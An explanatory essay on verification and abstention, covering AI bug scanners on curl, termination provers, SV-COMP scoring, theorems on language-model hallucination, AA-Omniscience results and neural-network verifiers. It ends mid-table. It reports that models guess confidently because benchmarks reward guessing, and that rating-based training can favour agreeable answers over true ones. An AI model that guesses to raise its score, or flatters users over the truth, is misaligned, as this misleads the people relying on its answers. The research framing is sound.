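On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. The company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl. Writing for AISLE in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) says that the system had sent 29 reports by the next day and that six vulnerabilities received CVEs. The other reports weren't necessarily false alarms, since a report can describe an ordinary bug or duplicate another report.

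Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers in November. The service rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs.

An empty list of bugs means only that the scanner hasn't found any yet. A program that reads just 100 bytes has 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 241 digits, and no scanner can run them all. A different scanner may try inputs that the first one missed. Bessey and colleagues had likewise observed that, among older tools, even a much better bug finder rarely finds everything that a weaker one does.

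Tests on known bugs can show that a scanner finds certain kinds of bugs well. Microsoft reports, for example, that MDASH found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and 100% in another. But these figures leave out undiscovered bugs, which may be the kinds scanners tend to miss. Someone who wanted to plant a bug could also test several against the available scanners first and use one that they all miss.

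## Termination provers and competitions that penalise wrong answers

No program can decide for every program whether it halts. Termination provers still answer this question for thousands of programs, and the best ones are almost never wrong. They usually have to prove that a program halts on every input, which is harder than deciding whether it halts on one. When a prover finds no proof either way, it gives no answer.

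### Loops that count down

Here is a loop that obviously halts, in which x is a whole number:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x − 1
```

A prover can show this with a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that never goes below zero and falls by at least 1 on every pass. Here x itself is a ranking function, so if x starts at 50, the loop can run at most 50 times.

A loop that adds 1 to x while x is less than y must terminate, because y − x falls on every pass and the loop stops once it is no longer positive. A prover can find this quantity by writing a formula with unknown coefficients, such as a·x + b·y, and solving for values that make the formula fall on every pass.

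To prove that a program can run forever, a prover looks for a set of states that the program never leaves. If the loop above added 1 to x instead of subtracting 1, a positive x would stay positive forever.

Some loops halt although no ranking function of this kind exists:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    either: x = x − 1, and y = any whole number
    or:     y = y − 1
```

Suppose x is 2 and y is 1. The next pass may set x to 1 and y to a million, and a million more passes may follow. A ranking function would have to start above a million. The same argument works for any other number, so no starting value is high enough.

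The loop still always halts. A prover can show this by comparing x first and looking at y only when x is unchanged, as a dictionary compares first letters before second ones. Every pass lowers the pair (x, y) in this order. x can fall only finitely many times, and between those falls y can only decrease, so the loop ends.

The next loop is shorter, but much harder:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even, n = n / 2
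    otherwise,    n = 3n + 1
```

If the loop starts from 7, the number climbs as high as 52 and reaches 1 after 16 passes. From 27, it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 passes. The Collatz conjecture states that the loop halts for every starting number. Computers have confirmed this for all numbers up to 2⁶⁸, but mathematicians have searched for decades without finding a proof. As with the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, a long run of successful tests is not a proof, so a prover has to abstain.

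### Microsoft's device drivers

An operating system controls disks, printers and other hardware through programs called device drivers. Windows calls a routine in the driver and expects it to return, so an endless loop there can freeze the computer. In 2006, Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko published Terminator, a prover that could handle more than 20,000 lines of code, and tested it on driver routines.

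Terminator keeps a list of quantities, such as x and y in the two-variable loop, and checks that for any two visits to the start of the loop, at least one quantity is lower at the later visit than at the earlier one. Comparing only consecutive visits would not be enough, because a loop that repeatedly moves one unit from x to y and then back again lowers one of the two on every pass but never ends. This loop fails Terminator's check because x and y are unchanged after two passes.

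The two-variable loop passes the check. If the first option ran at least once between two visits, x has fallen, since nothing raises it. Otherwise, y has fallen. If a loop fails the check, Terminator looks for a quantity that falls along the path that caused the failure and adds it to the list. It may never find a complete list, even for a loop that halts.

The check asks whether a program can reach a bad state, and Microsoft already had a tool for such questions, called SLAM. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier used SLAM to check drivers against rules such as "never acquire a lock that you already hold". Here is a typical loop:

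```
repeat:
    acquire the lock
    old = count
    if there is a request:
        release the lock
        count = count + 1
until count = old
release the lock
```

SLAM starts with a crude model that records only whether the driver holds the lock. In this model, the driver might find no request, keep the lock, repeat the loop and acquire the lock again. SLAM then checks this path against the real code and finds it impossible, because without a request, count still equals old and the loop ends. It adds the fact "count = old" to the model and checks again. The new model contains no violation, which proves that the driver obeys the rule.

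This process may also go on forever. If Static Driver Verifier ran out of time or memory, it reported that instead of a verdict. It couldn't report the latest suspected violation, because SLAM improves its model only after ruling that violation out.

Thomas Ball and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2010 that a new version of SLAM had cut the false-alarm rate from 25.7% to under 4% for one class of Windows drivers. For a newer class, the rate was below 0.05%. The improvement allowed Microsoft to make the tool a required check for Windows 7 drivers.

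### The Termination Competition

Researchers have compared termination provers since 2003, when they ran their tools on laptops in the same room. According to Termination Portal's *Termination Competition History*, participants invented problems on the spot and wrote them on a blackboard, and a team shouted "solved" when its program succeeded.

The rules are now stricter. Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2026* (2026) gives each tool 300 seconds per problem in the main run. The tool must answer YES, NO or MAYBE and then print a proof. It loses 10 points for a wrong answer that remains after the deadline for fixing bugs.

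This penalty applies only to answers known to be wrong. In 2026, two tools, VeryMax and KoAT, gave conflicting results on a program that calculates with whole numbers. At least one of them was wrong, but *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn 2026) reports that the conflict "could not be resolved".

Since 2007, some categories have helped to avoid this problem by having a separate program check each proof. The University of Innsbruck's *Tools of the CL-Group are Successful at International Competitions* (2025) explains that these checkers are fully verified, and that the competition uses them because the provers might contain bugs. In 2026, a bug in AProVE, which won several categories that year, led it to produce a faulty termination proof.

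The faulty proof was for a string-rewriting system, a set of rules for replacing parts of a text. For example, the rule "replace ab with ba" always halts, because each use lowers the number of pairs in which an a comes somewhere before a b by one. The mathematician Jörg Endrullis submitted 30 new rewriting problems, described as systems that run forever without looping. The tools left most of them unsolved, but they found loops in four and a proof that a fifth halts, all of which were certified. So the official description of a test problem may be wrong too, and a checked proof can expose the mistake.

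A tool called MnM contributed 131 new proofs in one category of string rewriting, while several other categories had none. T2, which came out of Microsoft's Terminator project, won the category for programs that calculate with whole numbers. The top four tools in that category finished within 25 points of one another, and all the tools together produced only five new proofs.

### Two points for a proof, minus 32 for a wrong one

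The yearly Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, includes termination among several properties of C programs. Others are memory safety and the absence of arithmetic overflows. Each tool has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. It answers "true" if the program has the required property, "false" if it doesn't, or "unknown". SV-COMP's *Call for Participation* sets the following scores:

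| Answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +2 | −32 |
| "False" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A crash, a timeout or running out of memory also counts as "unknown". "True" earns more because the organisers expect proving a program correct to be harder than finding an error in it. The penalties are large so that one right answer can't make up for a wrong one and a tool answering at random would score below zero.

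These scores determine how confident a tool should be before it answers. If the chance that the program has the property is p, answering "true" earns on average

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32 points.

This is more than the zero points for "unknown" only if p is above 32/34 = 16/17, or about 94.1%. The threshold for "false" is the same because its reward and penalty are both half as large.

| Chance of being right | Average points for "true" | Average points for "false" |
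|---|---|---|
| 80% | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| 90% | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| 95% | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| 99% | +1.66 | +0.83 |

If a right answer earns r points and a wrong one loses w, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w/(w + r). If the penalty is 10 times the reward, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A threshold of 99.9% requires a penalty 999 times the reward. Some researchers have proposed scoring language models in the same way.

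The penalties also make it pointless to always give the more common answer. In the 2026 category on whether a program can reach a marked error, 11,308 of the 14,375 programs were correct. A tool that always answered "true" would be right 79% of the time, but it would gain 22,616 points and lose 98,144, before SV-COMP adjusted for subcategory size.

All 6,789 programs in one subcategory were correct, so the same tool would have received full marks there if only the answer mattered. SV-COMP prevents this by requiring evidence, called a witness, for many answers. A witness for "false" describes how the program goes wrong, and a witness for "true" contains facts that help another tool reconstruct the proof. When a witness is required, a right answer earns nothing unless a checking tool confirms the witness. This raises the confidence threshold slightly. For example, if checkers confirm 80% of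 a tool's right answers, it should answer "true" only when its confidence is above 16/16.8, or about 95.2%.

A tool can lose many points because of this requirement. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that ESBMC-kind gave 2,456 correct but unconfirmed answers in the error-reaching category. It came second to CPAchecker despite giving more correct answers.

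Other competitions punish errors even more severely. The SAT Competition, for programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT, disqualifies a solver that gives a wrong solution or reports that a problem known to have a solution has none (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The Confluence Competition's *CoCo 2025 Results* (2025) exclude tools with incorrect answers. Under such a rule, a tool that is right 99% of the time would probably be eliminated within a few hundred problems.

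### How often the best tools were wrong

The next table shows the top three tools in SV-COMP 2026 on termination and on all C programs together. The last column covers abstentions, timeouts, crashes, and answers that SV-COMP didn't accept because a required witness was missing or invalid.

| Tasks | Tool | Right | Right but unconfirmed | Wrong | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination (2,146) | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 203 (9%) |
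| | UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 583 (27%) |
| | AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 | 0 | 1,093 (51%) |
| All C tasks (36,402) | UAutomizer | 16,550 (45%) | 736 | 10 | 19,106 (52%) |
| | CPAchecker | 21,632 (59%) | 930 | 4 | 13,836 (38%) |
| | Symbiotic | 16,158 (44%) | 347 | 5 | 19,892 (55%) |

PROTON's one error on termination was to report that a program could run forever when it always halts. Across all C tasks, UAutomizer raised seven false alarms and missed three violations, or about one error in 1,700 answers. Under the scoring rules, answering would be worthwhile even with an error rate of almost one in 17. The tools are more accurate than the scoring requires because most of them answer when they have found a proof or a violation, rather than estimating probabilities. Their errors therefore come mainly from faults in the tools or from a different interpretation of the C language.

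UAutomizer won overall although CPAchecker solved about 5,000 more tasks, because SV-COMP gives small categories as much weight as large ones.

The error rates would probably be higher on unfamiliar programs. SV-COMP lets teams practise on the tasks beforehand, fix their tools and dispute the expected answers, partly because C leaves some behaviour open to interpretation. In 2026, the organisers carried out 7.5 million practice runs. Researchers have contributed the tasks over the years, so the share a tool solves in the competition doesn't predict the share it would solve in a company's code.

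A tool can make more errors and still rank highly. In the category for concurrent programs, the newcomer iekke raised 44 false alarms and missed 22 violations. About 2.4% of its answers were wrong, but it took third place because it solved 2,473 of the 3,124 tasks. JBMC won the Java category despite missing 13 violations and raising one false alarm, an error rate of about 1%. A user who relied on JBMC's "true" answers to admit programs would care more about the 13 missed violations than about its rank.

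Infer, the analyser whose review comments Facebook's developers usually acted on, scored −131,447 points in the error-reaching category, according to the results page of SV-COMP (2026). On the 6,789 programs that were all correct, it scored −104,028. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 and rejected about 96% of these programs. The organisers ran Infer without support from its developers, who built it to point programmers to likely bugs in new code. A programmer can dismiss a mistaken comment in a minute, but in SV-COMP it cancels the points for finding 16 real bugs.

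## Language models that may answer "I don't know"

Termination provers are rarely wrong because most of them answer "unknown" unless they have found a proof. A language model can also abstain by answering "I don't know". A model that did this for every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Takuma Imamura therefore asks about coverage, meaning how large a set of questions a system can answer definitely without ever being wrong.

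### Sentences that arithmetic can settle

Imamura's main example is a formal theory of arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers with exact rules for proving theorems. Some sentences, such as 2 + 3 = 5, are provable in the theory. Others, such as 2 + 3 = 6, are refutable, meaning that their negation is provable. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind also has sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. An ideal assistant would answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one. For the rest, it could give any answer, including "I don't know".

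No program that always halts can do this. For any program F that answers every sentence with "yes", "no" or "I don't know", we can use a technique Gödel invented to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F answers no to G". Since F halts, we can prove within the theory what it answers to G by tracing its run step by step. Whatever the answer is, this proves or refutes G.

| F's answer to G | G is | Right answer |
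|---|---|---|
| Yes | refutable | No |
| No | provable | Yes |
| "I don't know" | refutable | No |

F never answers G correctly. If F makes no errors, it must abstain on G, even though the theory refutes G.

### How an abstaining system separates two sets

Imamura derives the result from a short lemma. Let A and B be two sets with no members in common, and suppose that a system answers yes to everything in A and no to everything in B. Let S be the set of all inputs to which it answers yes. S contains all of A, and it contains nothing from B because the system answers no there:

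A ⊆ S ⊆ everything outside B

So S is a separator, like the set that a gatekeeper needs between the programs it must admit and those it may admit. If the system always halts, S is also decidable, since we can run the system on any input and see whether it answers yes. This holds however often the system abstains on other inputs, because those inputs fall outside S.

Some pairs of sets are computably inseparable, meaning they have no decidable separator. No system that always halts can answer correctly for every member of both sets. The provable and refutable sentences of arithmetic form such a pair, as G shows.

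A program that may run forever can cover both sets. It checks all possible proofs in order of length and stops when it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. If neither proof exists, it searches forever, and it can't abstain because it never detects that there is no proof to find. With a time limit, it always halts but also abstains on sentences whose proofs are too long to find in time. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even a program that may run forever can't cover both.

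The obstacle disappears for decidable theories, such as Presburger arithmetic (which has addition but no multiplication) and the elementary theory of the real numbers. For these theories, an algorithm can answer every settled question correctly, although a particular language model may still get some wrong.

Even for ordinary arithmetic, the system must fail on infinitely many settled sentences, because a table of answers could correct any finite number of failures. But as with the diagonal theorem, these failures can still be rare. Imamura states that the result doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate.

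### Facts that appear once in the training data

Error rates depend on how often each question comes up, so theorems about them need probabilities. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work out such a fact from other facts, so it can only guess if the fact isn't in its training data. To simplify, they assume that every training document is true, contains at most one such fact, and comes from a source that never changes. The model generates statements without a prompt.

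Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it writes with about the same probability have an average frequency in real text that matches that probability.

Suppose ten training documents contain the facts A, A, A, B, B, B, C, C, D and E, one fact per document. Only D and E appear once. If we take out one document at random, there is a 2/10 chance that the other nine don't contain its fact. Comparing a new document from the same source with all ten is nearly the same, so the chance that its fact is new is also about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which originated with Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953.

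A model that predicts text well should therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300R − 7/√n.

Here M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents, divided by the number of documents, n. C measures miscalibration, and R is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones. Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 facts appear once, and there are a million false statements for each true one. Then M is 20%, 300R is 0.03% and 7/√n is 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model has C = 0, so it hallucinates in at least 20% − 0.03% − 0.7% = 19.27% of its statements.

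The bound varies with the type of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, if half of all posts about people's meals contain a fact found nowhere else, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about meals. Titles of published articles usually appear in many places, such as indexes and the authors' web pages, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. One possible cause is that a model is too small to store all the titles. The theorem also doesn't cover sums, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

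The theorem also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. This assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version without the condition on frequencies, but its error term grows with the number of training documents. According to *Innovation* (2026), that version becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

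Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, considered using the bound as an equation to predict hallucination rates. The coefficients varied too much between models and datasets, so they drew only qualitative conclusions about how the rate depends on one-time facts and miscalibration.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. In their setting, a program that repeats random training documents never hallucinates. It is miscalibrated, because it assigns 100% of its probability to known facts, although these make up only about 80% of new text. Its miscalibration C is therefore about 20%, which cancels M, so the bound allows a hallucination rate of zero.

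### From recognising valid text to writing it

A model that wrote only valid text could help to recognise it, so if valid text is hard to recognise, it must be hard to write. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to derive a bound that covers more kinds of error.

They imagine an exam in which half of the texts are real, valid ones and the other half are plausible but wrong texts chosen at random. If there are V valid texts and E wrong ones in total, the model takes the exam by accepting a text when it would write that text with a probability above 1/E. The bound is

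error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes a wrong text. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes the texts it accepts and how often those texts occur in real text.

To derive the bound, suppose that the model accepts a share a of the wrong texts and rejects a share r of real text. It writes each accepted wrong text with a probability above 1/E, so these texts contribute at least a to its error rate. If δ is zero, it also writes rejected texts with a total probability of r. At most V of these are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so the rejected wrong texts contribute at least r − V/E. The error rate is therefore at least a + r − V/E, and the misclassification rate is (a + r)/2 because each half of the exam counts equally.

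For example, suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people appear equally often in real text, and a model has learned 800 of them. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364,000.

| Statements | Number | Probability of each | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, about the 800 | 800 | 1/1,000 | Accept |
| False, about the 800 | 291,200 | 0 | Reject |
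| Any date for the other 200 people | 73,000 | 1/365,000 | Reject |

The model rejects 20% of the valid statements and accepts no invalid ones, so its misclassification rate is 10%. The bound gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.27%, or about 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model picks a random date for each of the 200 other people and is nearly always wrong.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know", which counts as valid. Let s be the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For arbitrary facts with m possible wrong answers each, they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

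error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 20%, m = 364 and a billion examples, a calibrated model errs at least 18.9% of the time. The paper also gives an efficient method for producing a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about s, so the bound can't be raised much.

Other errors don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. DeepSeek-V3 could have avoided the error by answering "I don't know", but R1's correct answer shows that abstaining wasn't necessary.

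### Base models and finished products

These bounds apply to a base model, which has been pretrained to predict text but not trained further. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1 would be such an improvement.

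Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and this post-training can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. By their theorem, such a system must be miscalibrated, and GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions became less calibrated during post-training.

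The theorem is about calibration as a predictor of text. A model can lack that kind of calibration and still estimate its own accuracy well enough to know when to abstain. For example, a model that is a poor predictor of documents stating a stranger's birthday could still correctly estimate that each date has a 1/365 chance of being right, and answer "I don't know" for that reason.

### Why tests reward guessing

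If post-training can teach abstention, the bounds for base models don't explain why finished models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lose points and may gain one. A model that guesses a random birthday for each of 10,000 strangers would score about 27 points on average, while a model that always answers "I don't know" would score none.

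Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change much as long as the main tests reward guessing. Access to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

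Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as SV-COMP does. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w and "I don't know" earns 0, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above w/(w + 1). To set this threshold at a chosen confidence t, a tester needs a penalty of

w = t / (1 − t).

| Confidence threshold, t | Penalty for a wrong answer, w |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
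| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, because whether a model should answer or abstain depends on it. They also want this scoring added to existing tests such as SWE-bench, which measures whether models can fix software. A tester could then ask the same questions with several thresholds and check that the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and that its remaining answers are accurate enough for each threshold.

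The calculation shows what a model should do to maximise its score. It can't show how much of the guessing by real models is due to test scores, which is an empirical question.

### How often current models abstain

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The test penalises wrong answers but not abstentions, and its current version has 3,000 questions from fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

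The test reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50%.

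When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which rarely abstained, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for a later Google model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%. The next table converts these figures into shares of all questions.

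| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Errors among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40.5% | 5.5% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 18.9% | 18.1% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 13% |

Argon gave slightly fewer right answers than the older Gemini 3 Pro and less than a fifth as many wrong ones. Most of the difference comes from questions on which Gemini 3 Pro guessed wrongly and Argon declined to answer. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment on abstention, but it shows that a developer can greatly reduce errors without improving accuracy.

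Argon and Astra had nearly the same net score, 42 and 43. Which of them is preferable depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Here are their points per 100 questions under other penalties, calculated from the same rounded figures:

| Penalty | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 6.3 |
| 9 | −17.5 | −107.1 |

Astra is better if errors carry no penalty, and Argon is better once the penalty is above about 1.1. With a penalty of 9, both do worse than a program that always answers "I don't know". Either model might have abstained more if the questions had stated that penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state it.

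Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% wrongly, more than Gemini 4 Carbon does. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

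A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly, since a program that never answers would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Test makers have adopted part of what Kalai and colleagues proposed. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. With the September figures, Argon would get 9.25 of these 15 points and Astra 8.75, although Astra gets more questions right. But another 10% of the ranking comes from HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the test Humanity's Last Exam, on which Artificial Analysis still counts only right answers. The separate Artificial Analysis Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to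 decline.

### What abstention costs

Abstaining also removes right answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions and can't tell which answers would be right. If it answers them all, it gets about 400 right and 600 wrong. If it abstains on all of them, it avoids about 600 errors but loses about 400 right answers. To avoid the errors while keeping more of the right answers, it would have to judge better which of its guesses are reliable.

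Argon may have lost some correct answers by saying "I don't know". Its accuracy was five points below that of its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, but Argon may have been able to give others reliably. The published scores can't separate the two, because they don't show what Argon would have answered if forced to guess.

For some uses, the answers lost when a model says "I don't know" matter more than the errors avoided. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in a minute may want every guess, but a nurse checking a dose has no such quick test. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it causes, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user.

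A model can also give a less specific answer instead of none. Asked for a birthday, it might reply "sometime in autumn", which is much more likely to be right than an exact date and still tells the user something. Tests that grade answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" may give such answers too little credit. Long answers raise a similar problem. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one false sentence as an error, the same as one that is entirely invented, though they note that counting the individual falsehoods would be natural.

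Users may not welcome abstention even when it makes a model more accurate. Imamura cites 2024 experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria in which many users preferred false answers, stated confidently or without any warning, to an admission that the model didn't know. Imamura also cites research by Sharma and colleagues suggesting that people sometimes rate agreeable or well-written answers above true ones. Developers who train models on such ratings may teach them to guess, even if every public test penalises wrong answers.

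## Verifiers for neural networks

Tests such as AA-Omniscience measure how often a model errs on a sample of questions. A verifier for neural networks instead tries to prove that a network satisfies a rule on every input in a given range. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a trained network always halts and, if there are finitely many possible inputs, a checker could in principle try them all.

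Neural networks are hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Verifiers therefore have to analyze enormous sets of inputs at once, as Astrée does for C programs.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Many networks consist of neurons that compute ReLU(x), which is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is either on, passing its value along, or off. If we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly check whether that formula ever breaks a simple rule. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

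Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that this problem is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can check in polynomial time whether a given on–off pattern allows a violation. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because we can turn any 3-SAT problem into a network.

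To do this, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable. For the condition "x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₃ is true", add the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃).

If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The formula has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s makes all such neurons output 0. Setting every input to ½ also makes them all output 0, even if the formula has no solution, so the network needs another output that detects fractions. For each variable, it can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

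A verifier that could always tell whether such a network has an input with all these values at 0 would solve 3-SAT. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier can always give the right answer, though the networks people build may be easier to check.

### Bounds and splitting

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

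Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a − b and b − a the range [−1, 1], so each neuron lies in [0, 1] and y lies in [0, 2], which is too wide a range to prove the bound. The two neurons can't both output 1, since one of them is always off, but the intervals don't capture this.

The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, the second neuron is off and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first neuron is off and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so the proof is complete.

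A better kind of bound avoids this split. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. A method called CROWN uses such lines and keeps a and b in its formulas instead of replacing them with ranges. Here it gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

But lines aren't always enough either. Suppose the rule is that y never exceeds a + b. From the lines we get y − a − b ≤ 1 − a − b, which is 1 when both inputs are 0, so the verifier can't prove the rule with the lines alone. After the split, y − a − b is −2b in the first case and −2a in the second. Neither can be positive, so the rule is proved.

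| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on y − a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Lines | 1 | 1 |
| Lines after splitting | 1 | 0 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0 |

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding lines with splitting into cases. The α part adjusts the slope of the line below each ReLU to get tighter bounds. Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is valid, but some give tighter bounds than others. If the bounds still don't prove the rule, the verifier splits on a neuron that could be on or off and computes new bounds for each case. The β part builds the assumption that the neuron is on, or that it is off, into the bounds for that case. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of cases at once.

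Splitting every uncertain neuron would eventually settle the question, but the number of cases can double with each split. The verifier therefore depends on bounds tight enough to resolve most cases early. If it runs out of time, it abstains. Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

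### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools every year at VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong result, and gets nothing if it abstains. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 150/160, or 93.75%, almost the same threshold as in SV-COMP.

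The main track had 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN did on some of the task sets.

| Task set | Parameters per network | Rule | Solved |
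|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advice for avoiding aircraft collisions meets given conditions | 186 of 186 |
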